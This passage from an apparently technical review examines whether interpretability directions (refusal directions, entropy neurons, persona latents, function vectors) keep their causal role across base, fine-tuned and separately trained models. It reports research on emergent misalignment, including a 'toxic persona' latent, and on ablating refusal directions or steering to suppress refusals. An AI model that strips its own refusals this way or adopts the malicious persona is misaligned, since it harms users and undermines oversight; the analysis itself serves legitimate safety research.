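The refusal direction behaved very differently. Du and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, choosing the layer and token position that worked best in each model. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from Tulu and Instruct. They then ablated each direction on 100 harmful prompts and added it on 100 harmless ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

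| Model | Direction from | Refusals of harmful prompts after ablation | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Llama base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Llama Tulu | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Llama Tulu | Tulu | 79% | 100% |
| Llama Tulu | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Llama Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Llama Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
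| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 36% | 98% |
| Llama Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

In the Instruct model, ablating the native direction removed nearly all refusals, while ablating the base direction removed almost none. In this case, a researcher who first compared the geometry of the two directions would have had no reason to expect the transfer to work. But that comparison requires a direction from the target model, and a researcher who already has one has little need for the transferred direction.

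Ablating the base direction did little in the base model either, where refusals fell only from 21% to 17%. The direction barely had this role to begin with, so the ablation result doesn't show that it lost the role. The addition result is better evidence of a loss, because the same vector made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts and the Instruct model only 8%. But Du and colleagues added the vectors at their natural lengths, and they don't say whether longer ones would have worked.

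The Tulu model is an exception. The base model's direction had a low cosine similarity with Tulu's own, yet adding it made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than it produced in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refuse, and that the Instruct model's later preference tuning may have reduced this tendency. They can't test this with these models because Instruct isn't a further-trained version of Tulu. They also don't report a random-vector control, so they can't rule out that Tulu might refuse after almost any large disturbance, much as adding noise makes the distilled Llama backtrack more.

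Results varied in other model families. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the native direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to zero, while ablating the base direction cut them only to 87%. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base direction did nearly as well as the native one, cutting refusals from 85% to 13%, while the native direction cut them to 4%. But a direction that works well when ablated can work poorly when added. Adding the base direction made Qwen refuse only 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 68% for the native direction.

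Du and colleagues say that post-training changes the refusal direction, but it may mostly change which prompts push activations along a direction the base model can already use. They cite earlier work in which Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and used them successfully in base models. If the base model's later layers already respond to the chat model's direction, that part of its causal role existed before fine-tuning. A difference of means from the base model would then miss the direction because harmful prompts don't yet produce much of it. The prompt formats and token positions also differed between the base and post-trained models, which would further lower the cosine similarity between their refusal directions.

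### Entropy neurons

Post-trained models often differ from their base models in confidence, and Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons explain this. Entropy neurons are neurons in the last MLP that adjust confidence through the final normalisation. To identify them, Du and colleagues took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and kept the ten whose outputs changed the scores of different tokens most evenly.

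In five comparisons across Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 8 to 10 of the 10 entropy neurons were the same before and after post-training. The shared neurons also had very similar weight statistics. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence.

The overlap doesn't show that, because output weights determine what a neuron writes when it is active, but not how active it is. If post-training doubled the activations of all ten neurons, the same neurons would still top the list, but the model would be less confident. The final normalisation can also respond differently, which is why three such neurons lost their effect when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. Du and colleagues could have ablated the neurons in both models and compared the change in confidence, but they don't report doing so.

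### Persona features

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning might give an existing direction a new role, or it might strengthen the activation of a direction that already had that role.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports the second answer. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4o and its misaligned fine-tunes on 44 prompts and encoded the activations with their base-model SAE. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million latents whose average activation had risen most after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while at least 90% of responses stayed coherent.

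The strongest was latent 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions. Adding its decoder direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned fine-tunes behave better. The direction therefore pushed behaviour the same way before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed how active the latent was, and its activity alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their sample.

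By contrast, Ward and colleagues' direction had no effect in the base model. The two results aren't fully comparable, though. OpenAI's SAE came from the GPT-4o base model, but both steering tests used models that had already been post-trained. The tests show that OpenAI's direction kept its role during a further, narrow fine-tune, but not whether it would have had that role in the base model. The OpenAI researchers also caution that this fine-tuning was brief, so the models' representations were likely to stay similar. Longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

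A rise in activation didn't always come with a change in behaviour. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, latent 10 became more active with as little as 5% bad data, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score became clearly positive only when bad examples made up between 25 and 75% of the mixture. This would be expected if the later layers respond only once enough of the direction is present, although the researchers didn't test this. The ten latents also had different effects. Latent 10 led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with a single latent.

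In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight chat models with publicly available SAEs. For each model, they fine-tuned one version on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, and compared the two. This comparison should cancel out differences that come only from learning about medicine or law. The versions fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35% of test questions.

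They chose about 30 latents per model, mostly ones whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. One in five of these could induce misalignment in an aligned model. Steering with the most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 random latents from the 200 whose activations had risen most. The average misalignment rates were 0.2% or lower, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen latents.

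The control matters when comparing activations between models, because all of these latents had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning but few of them could cause the behaviour. Among the candidates, the size of the increase also didn't predict how well a latent steered. The causal role also looks less uniform in Vetter and colleagues' results than it did in GPT-4o. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields, but the latents that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently remove it, so a direction can be sufficient for a behaviour in a model without being what the fine-tune relies on.

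Two other studies also found that a model responds to such directions before it becomes misaligned. One of them, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), computes the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same inputs. Adding this vector to the original model induced emergent misalignment. By contrast, Ward and colleagues saw no backtracking when they added a vector from their fine-tuned model to that model's original version.

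One possible reason for the difference is that pre-training text contains plenty of villains and sarcastic narrators, so the original models can already write like them. It probably contains far fewer writers who interrupt a solution to say "Wait". OpenAI also used only 6,000 examples per fine-tune, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 for the distilled Qwen model that Hu and colleagues studied, which gave far more opportunity to build a new response.

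Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, went further and removed the directions during fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before this fine-tuning, read identical responses twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the two sets of activations gave four directions for each of four subjects. The overlap score between directions for different subjects was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

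Adding these directions to the original model induced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, depending on the strength. Projecting them out of the residual stream throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. This appears to show that the fine-tune needs directions the model already had.

But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, as Nadaf acknowledges. It may have prevented broad misalignment only because it kept the model from learning much at all during fine-tuning. In that case, the directions would matter for learning the bad advice, not specifically for generalising from it. All the measurements also come from a single model that had already been instruction-tuned, so we can't tell whether the directions had this role in the base model or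 acquired it during instruction tuning.

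## Transfer between separately trained models

Models that started from different random weights don't share coordinates, so researchers have to fit a map between their residual streams before they can transfer a direction. If the mapped direction doesn't have the same effect in the target model, either the map distorted it or the target model uses it differently, and it is often hard to tell which.

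### Fitting the map

To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same texts. Let $x_i$ be the source model's activation at one layer on text $i$, and $y_i$ the target model's activation at a chosen layer on the same text. Least squares picks the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|W x_i + b - y_i\|^2$$

A direction $d$ from the source becomes $Wd$ in the target. The offset drops out because a direction is a difference between activations.

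This objective depends on the target's activations but not on what the target does with them. To take that into account, one would run the mapped and the real activations through the target's later layers $F$ and compare the results:

$$\sum_i \|F(Wx_i+b)-F(y_i)\|^2 \approx \sum_i \|J_i\,(Wx_i+b-y_i)\|^2$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of those layers at $y_i$. Chen and colleagues considered training their maps on next-token prediction, which would also have involved the later layers. But that would have meant passing gradients through the later halves of both models, and they found the squared error on activations good enough. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, made the same choice for 42 pairs of models. Their map can build each target layer's activation from several source layers, but they still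 train it only to reduce the squared error.

Leaving out the later layers does limited harm in the ideal case, because least squares predicts each direction of the target's stream separately and doesn't give up accuracy along one to gain it along another. If $J_i$ were the same for every text, the ordinary least-squares solution would also minimise the weighted error. But the map may still miss a low-variance direction on which the later layers depend heavily, and this would barely lower explained variance.

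Real maps also fall short of the ideal because streams have thousands of dimensions and the fitting texts are limited. Researchers often fit these maps with ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ to keep the map's weights small. The penalty shrinks the mapped version of a direction more when the source's activations vary less along it. If $s$ is the total squared variation along a principal direction of the fitting data, ridge regression multiplies the mapped version of that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, a direction with $s = 100$ keeps 91% of its length, and one with $s = 1$ keeps 9%.

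Suppose a refusal direction has equal components along these two directions, and a perfect map would preserve all lengths and angles. The ridge map keeps most of the first component and loses most of the second, so its version of the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.77 with the correct one. How much of each component survives depends on the fitting texts, not on which component the target model uses.

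### Small and large models from one family

Chen and colleagues trained maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families, with a penalty that made each map approximately undo the other. To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and ran its later layers. The table shows the resulting next-token loss.

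| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A large model can be expected to perform somewhat worse on activations from a small model, which may not represent everything the large one does. In the Gemma pair, though, it also performed much worse than the small model. The large model's later layers had a loss of 3.28 on the mapped activations, while the small model's own later layers had a loss of 2.52 on the originals. Mapping the activations to the large model's space and back gave a loss of 2.53, so the mapped activations still contained nearly everything the small model needed, but in a form that the large model's layers used badly. Chen and colleagues attribute this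 to a gap between how the two models use their activation spaces. The large model might also have received unfamiliar inputs, because the map can't supply features that only the large model has.

Transferring an SAE involves mapping the large model's activation down, applying the small model's SAE, and mapping the reconstruction back up. Since every step except the SAE's nonlinearity is affine, the maps can be merged into the SAE's weights. For Gemma, the transferred SAEs left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because their latents can occupy only as many dimensions as the small model's stream has. They were more useful as a starting point for further training. In Pythia, starting from the transferred SAE took 30 to 50% less compute to reach a high explained variance than starting from random weights, even counting the compute used to fit the map.

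Probes transferred better. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's activations did about as well on activations mapped from the 160M model as a probe trained directly on the 160M model's activations. But a probe bypasses the model's later layers, so its accuracy doesn't show how those layers use the activations.

The steering experiment does test a causal role. Chen and colleagues computed vectors for answering in various European languages and transferred them between the two Gemma models. On 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language, the transferred vectors made the target model answer in the intended language much more often on average. They worked about as well as the target's own vectors for some languages but hardly worked for others. The successes are fairly convincing even without a random control, because a random disturbance is unlikely to make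 a model answer in Danish. Transfer worked better for more common languages, perhaps because the texts used to fit the maps contained more of them. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

Chen and colleagues also transferred a few individual latents from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Two that resemble entropy neurons still had large activations and still wrote mostly along directions that have almost no effect through the output matrix. This doesn't establish that they still regulate confidence, since Baroni and colleagues found neurons that kept such weights but lost their effect. Chen and colleagues did test the effect of another latent, which in GPT-2 Small makes an attention head attend more to the start of the text, largely switching the head off. After the transfer, it had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 Medium, but for reasons they could not explain,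 it also acted there as the opposite kind of feature, one that switches attention on.

### Which texts the map has seen

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) think that transfer succeeds when the fitting texts cover the kind of input on which the direction matters. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a ridge map and transferred a refusal direction, a direction that scores candidate answers by correctness, and a sentiment probe. They steered only with the refusal direction, so only its transfer was tested for a causal role.

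They measured transfer by the share of the target's own effect that the transferred direction reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{carried}-E_0}{E_{native}-E_0}$$

For a refusal direction, $E$ is the share of harmless prompts the target model refuses when the direction is added, and $E_0$ is the share it refuses without steering. The correctness columns below use the gain in accuracy on multiple-choice questions from ARC (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

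| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal, direction added | Refusal, direction ablated | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts from the direction's own task | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% |
| Only school mathematics | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% |
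| No map, random direction | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% |

For refusal, the prompts from the direction's own task were harmful and harmless instructions, and sixteen of each were enough to raise recovery to 102%. For the correctness direction, the ARC score was only 16% even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. Matching the subject matter wasn't enough because that direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the fitting texts contained only questions.

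Their coverage score measures how much of a source direction $\delta$ survives the ridge penalty:

$$c = \frac{\|S_\lambda\,\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

$S_\lambda$ multiplies the component of $\delta$ along each principal direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$, so $c$ is 0.65 in the example with two components. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a linear relation holds between the two models' activations, both on the fitting texts and on the prompts that define the direction, then the angle $\theta$ between the expected mapped direction and the target's own satisfies

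$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ depends on the pair and the direction. The score tracked success well. Refusal transfers with $c$ of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those with $c$ below 0.8 recovered 4%.

This result explains when the map finds the target's own direction, but not why that direction has the same causal role in both models. The proof doesn't cover the later layers. Armstrong and colleagues also included only targets whose own refusal direction already worked, so a mapped direction close to it was likely to work too. If a model represented harmfulness in the usual way but didn't use that representation to refuse, the geometry could match perfectly and the transfer would still fail.

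Their data include nearly the reverse case. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse at most 20% of harmless ones. They therefore excluded it as a target but kept it as a source for the other ten models. When the map used 16 prompts of each kind, 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the target's effect. Mistral supplied the direction in 50 of the 500 runs, so even if every failed run was one of these, about two thirds of them reached that level. A transferred direction can therefore control refusal in the target even though it had little control over refusal in the source.

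This makes sense when the map is fitted on harmful and harmless prompts from both models, because it can then learn the target's own difference between them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer is unnecessary in that case. A direction computed in the target from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the mapped direction. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence that the models share something more general, since that map was fitted without added harmful instructions.

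Coverage also failed to predict which pairs would do well with the map from ordinary questions. A measure that uses the target's later layers was a better predictor. Armstrong and colleagues put mapped activations from ordinary prompts into the target and measured the KL divergence between its resulting predictions and its normal ones. For a given target, sources with a lower divergence tended to transfer refusal better. Choosing the source with the lowest divergence raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

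### Misalignment directions and matched controls

A mapped direction can change behaviour a lot without doing better than a random one. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned models put code in their answers to 43 to 76 of 115 prompts unrelated to programming, compared with 4 before fine-tuning. Syed used this count as the measure of misalignment.

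Syed computed a direction in each of four models as the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before. Subtracting this direction reduced the number of answers with code by 21 to 51. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length changed the count by at most 2 in three of the models, but results for Gemma, the fourth, were mixed. Fine-tuning on secure code with the same settings produced no such direction in Qwen, the only model Syed tested this way, so the direction reflects what the training examples contained.

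Syed then used ridge regression to map each model's direction into the other three. Six of the twelve mapped directions reduced the count, by 13 to 46. A direction counted as specific only if each control vector had less than half its effect. All six failed this test against a random vector, a perpendicular vector or both. Syed concludes that the mapped directions have real but nonspecific effects, perhaps because the target models are sensitive to many disturbances.

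The length of the mapped vectors may explain much of this. All six went into the three models where random vectors as long as the model's own direction had almost no effect, but control vectors as long as the mapped direction had large effects. The obvious explanation is that the mapped vectors were longer, since Syed's formula doesn't rescale them, and that almost any vector of that length suppresses code. Armstrong and colleagues gave native, mapped and random vectors the same length, and their random ones recovered only 1% of the refusal effect. A disturbance is also less likely to produce a refusal by accident than to remove code from an answer.

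Syed's intervention also provides little evidence about later components. It changed the stream only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. No attention head or MLP reads the stream after that layer, so the intervention, as described, could directly affect only the first token of the answer. It therefore tests only how the output matrix responds to the direction.

### Alignment without an effect on generation

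Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, transferred whole activations instead of directions. For each of three pairs of decoder-only models, the study trained a small nonlinear network to map the source model's activations to the target's. To test the fit, it compared the mapped activation for a question with the target's own activations for 20 questions. The nearest one belonged to the right question 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

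For the causal test, the study gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced its middle-layer activation at the last token with a mapped one. The model then wrote up to 25 tokens, and the study checked whether the activations for this text were closest to those for the source question. In the control, the mapped activation came from a different question.

| Source and target | Correct match from the mapped activation | Correct match after generation | Control |
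|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The three maps fitted about equally well, but only the one into Phi-3-mini had a detectable effect. With that map, the model usually wrote text that was related to the question but didn't answer it. For example, after an activation for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle.

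These results are too weak to show that Mistral uses the information differently. The 23.3% is 7 of 30 trials, which came from only ten questions with three random seeds each. The corrected p-value of 0.047 treats the trials as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study also didn't test Mistral with its own activations for the questions. If those had no effect either, the problem would be the method of replacing a single activation rather than the transfer. The paper mentions the choice of layer, Mistral's lack of instruction tuning and its reduced numerical precision as other possible causes.

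Armstrong and colleagues cite *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) to support the view that models can share information that has little influence on their answers. Usama and Chang gave 16 instruction-tuned models 800 reasoning problems. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether another model would. It was right 66% of the time on average. When they removed the probe's directions from each model's activations, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed. On a larger set of problems that most of the models could solve, 5.5% changed.

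The evidence that the models share this information is weak, though. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, and the transferred probe improved on that by only about 3 percentage points. Removing directions that carry so little information would be unlikely to change many answers. Usama and Chang also don't explain how they applied a probe to models with streams of different widths.

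Even a much better probe wouldn't settle whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A model doesn't need to represent how likely it is to get a problem right in order to answer it. A probe might be able to tell from the activations that a problem is hard only because hard problems look different. The study is therefore an example of information that a probe can read and the model may not use, but it doesn't show that two models use the same direction differently.

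Usama and Chang also compared how different models arrange the same problems relative to one another, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical arrangements. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before the probe could first predict success and 0.274 in the layers after that. They conclude that models process their inputs similarly but produce their answers differently. High scores should be interpreted with caution, however, because similar architectures alone can evidently produce them. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while the trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison.

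### One dictionary for several models

One can train a single dictionary on several models instead of fitting a map afterwards, much as a crosscoder does for a base model and its chat version. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this with four base models of roughly a billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a latent with a given number is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The SAE is trained to reconstruct each model's activations from that model's own latents and from those of the other models. As with fitted maps, the objective doesn't include the later layers.

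The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the models' activations with its reconstructions, it recovered 95.7% of the loss, compared with 96.3% for separate SAEs. By these measures, the shared dictionary fit the models almost as well as separate SAEs did. The typical latent's activations also had a correlation of nearly 0.8 between models.

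The evidence about what the latents do is more mixed. An automated evaluation scored descriptions of 100 latents in each model. Scores for how well a description matched the inputs that activate a latent had correlations of about 0.9 between models. Scores for whether intervening on the latent had the described effect had a correlation of only 0.37 or 0.46, depending on how the descriptions were chosen. Each latent also received an input score and an output score, following earlier work by Arad and colleagues on choosing latents for steering. Across the six pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores.

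Ognev and colleagues call this partial functional alignment, which seems right, but the two numbers are hard to interpret. A correlation between output scores measures whether latents that score high in one model also score high in another, but two latents could have equal scores and still promote different words. Noise in the scores would also lower the correlation, even if the latents had identical roles. Measuring the scores twice in the same model would show how high the correlation could go. The input scores agreed hardly better than the output scores, so these figures alone aren't evidence that the models share what activates a latent but not what it does.

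In more direct tests, the same latent promoted overlapping sets of words in different models, far more than mismatched latents did, and steering with it at matched strengths moved each model towards the same concept. The overlap was well short of complete, and latents that detect particular tokens never worked for steering in any model. Ognev and colleagues conclude that shared latents give researchers a common way to study the models, though part of what each model computes with them is specific to that model.

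### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers can sometimes write down the whole computation that uses a direction in a very small model, which nobody can do for a large one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. A linear map can match the embeddings of two such networks almost perfectly, but the paper argued that the networks can still add the numbers in different ways.

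In the Clock method, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles:

$$\cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$$

In the Pizza method, it starts from the average of the two points:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The average of the two numbers' positions lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends on $a+b$, but its distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although their sum is different. A Pizza network needs other circles with different spacings to distinguish these pairs, whereas the Clock method works equally well for every pair. One can therefore look for the difference in the outputs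 by checking whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

Later work disputes that these are two distinct algorithms. If it is right, the networks do not use similar embeddings in different ways, and the apparent contrast came from how researchers described the computation.

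## How experiments can tell these mechanisms apart

Suppose a direction from a source model closely matches a target model's activations, but intervening on it has a weaker effect in the target than in the source. A changed readout, a shifted threshold and a split feature could each explain this. Each would produce different results when a researcher varies the steering strength, swaps weights between the models or moves several latents at once.

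| Mechanism | Response as steering gets stronger | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed readout weights | The slope differs, even for small amounts of steering | Restoring the source's reading weights restores the effect |
| Shifted threshold | The response begins at a different strength, then rises about as steeply | Restoring the neuron's old starting input restores the effect |
| Split features | The best-matching single latent has a weak effect at every strength | Moving several target latents together restores the effect |
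| Repurposing | The target shows a behaviour that the source doesn't show at any usable strength | Steering both models with the same vector from the source produces the behaviour only in the target |

The prediction about slopes depends on the later neurons already being active. If they are inactive in both models, steering by a small amount has almost no effect in either, regardless of the weights. With a smooth activation function such as GeLU, shifting a neuron's starting input also slightly changes its initial slope.

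Restoring the reading weights means copying the input weights of later heads and neurons from the source into the target. This makes sense only if the models share coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tune do. The resulting hybrid may also be too damaged to interpret, which was a concern with the one built from a reasoning model and its base model's MLPs. Researchers can check for such damage by testing whether directions that transferred normally before the weights were copied still have their usual effects afterward.

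Repurposing is an outcome that either changed readout weights or a lower threshold can produce. Splitting can also be involved if the target model has divided the direction and only one part drives the new behaviour. A researcher who finds repurposing by steering both models with the same vector therefore still has to find its cause.

### An invented set of response curves

The numbers in this example are invented outputs of one later component. In the source model, the output rises by one unit for each unit of steering. In target A, the component's weight on the direction is 40% of the source's. In target B, the weights match the source's, but the component doesn't respond until the steering exceeds 3. In target C, the later layers are unchanged, but the dictionary splits the concept among three latents, and the researcher steers with the one closest to the source's direction.

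| Intervention | Source | A: changed readout | B: shifted threshold | C: split feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Strength 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Strength 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strength 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Strength 5, source's reading weights restored | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Strength 5, latents moved together | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

At strength 5, all three targets give the same result. Trying other strengths identifies B, which has no effect at 3 and nearly as much effect as the source at 10. But A and C respond identically at every strength, so only the follow-up tests distinguish them.

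In the last row, the researcher moves the latents in proportions that make their decoder directions add up to the old direction. For C, an easier test is to steer with the source's direction itself. The output would be 5, because the later layers still respond to that direction as before. If the target's later layers haven't changed, a weak effect from a matched latent comes from a poor match.

Changing many latents at once is also more likely to affect the behaviour by accident, so this test needs a control. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a good one when they ablated groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a prompt and give the label that earlier examples had assigned to them. They kept only prompts the model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing nine latents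 active on nearly all of these prompts cut accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine random latents with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

The same curves can show how a difference in thresholds might be mistaken for repurposing. Suppose that for another behaviour, the target starts responding at strength 2 and the source at strength 12. An experiment that stops at 10 finds the behaviour only in the target. At 15, the source's output would be 3 and the target's 13, so both models use the direction, but the source needs a higher strength. If the source's text becomes incoherent above 10, the experiment can't distinguish a higher threshold from repurposing.

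### Measuring a whole curve

Real responses usually level off, since a model can't refuse more than 100% of requests. This makes a changed readout harder to distinguish from a threshold. Suppose the response to steering strength $\alpha$ is $g(w\alpha-\theta)$, where $g$ is an increasing function, $w$ is the readout weight and $\theta$ sets the threshold. The strength needed to reach a response level $q$ is

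$$\alpha_q = \frac{g^{-1}(q)+\theta}{w}$$

Let $\alpha_q$ be the strength at which the response reaches a fraction $q$ of its full size. Raising the threshold $\theta$ adds the same amount to every $\alpha_q$, whereas lowering the readout weight $w$ multiplies them all by the same factor. If the source reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of the full response at strengths 4, 6 and 8, a higher threshold might move these to 8, 10 and 12. Halving the readout weight would move them to 8, 12 and 16. The midpoint rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing several points on the curve.

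Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured curves of effect against steering strength in models used both as chatbots and as agents that call tools over several turns. Each model had the same weights in both settings. A vector that suppresses refusals in Qwen2.5-7B reached half its effect at strength 17.0 in chat but at 6.2 in the agent setting. The ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 2.6 down to 0.87, depending on the strength. In all five cases with usable curves, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so an experiment at one strength could have found a larger effect in either setting.

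Sliding one curve sideways explained the difference better than rescaling its height in all five cases, or in four when Pinto left out the highest strengths. But in three of the five, the 25% and 75% points moved by different amounts, so the curves had changed shape as well as position. Some of the evidence is also limited, because Pinto dropped incoherent responses, which left only eight matched prompts at one strength. Still, the result suggests a risk in comparing models. If a base model reads plain text and its fine-tune reads a chat template, the difference in format alone could shift the curve.

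A fitted curve can also be badly wrong. In one excluded case, OLMo-2-7B's response as an agent rose to nearly 100% at strength 30, then fell to zero at 43 because its text had become incoherent. The fit put the agent midpoint 20.4 units above the chat midpoint, but the points where the measured responses crossed the halfway level put it 3.6 units below. Some curves aren't monotonic even without such a collapse. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that medium amounts of a vector for eagerness to use tools made performance worse, while larger ones pushed the model into a new, stable pattern of behaviour. Activation plateaus could also make a response flat over one range and steep over the next.

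### A source model that can't show the behaviour

Steering may fail in the source model because that model can't produce the behaviour under any conditions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides data that distinguish this inability from a failure to respond to a direction. Nadaf computed function vectors for twelve tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. A function vector makes a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Each one is the average activation on prompts with five worked examples minus the average on prompts with none.

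| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy with no examples | With five examples | With no examples, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, capital of a country | 8% | 84% | 66.5% |
| Base, category of an object | 4% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Instruct, category of an object | 8% | 37% | 41.2% |

The base model can name capitals but needs a cue, which either examples or the vector can supply. It almost never names categories correctly, even with examples. If a category direction taken from the base model worked only in the Instruct model, a simpler explanation than repurposing would be that the base model can't do the task as tested. Across the six models, accuracy without examples correlated with steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, so these vectors mostly help with tasks a model can already partly do.

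The same check would help with the backtracking direction. If worked examples full of "Wait" made the base model backtrack, its failure to respond to the vector would be much better evidence that its later layers don't use the direction to produce backtracking.

### Unequal steering strengths

The same coefficient can be a large disturbance in one model and a negligible one in another. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors against sycophancy began to beat random vectors in Gemma at a coefficient of about 1,000 and had their largest effect at 2,000. In Qwen, the curves were already steep at 200 and some conditions broke down at 500. Nadaf's function vectors had an average length of about 280 in Gemma and 10 to 13 in Mistral, so a coefficient of 2 would add a much longer vector in Gemma than in Mistral.

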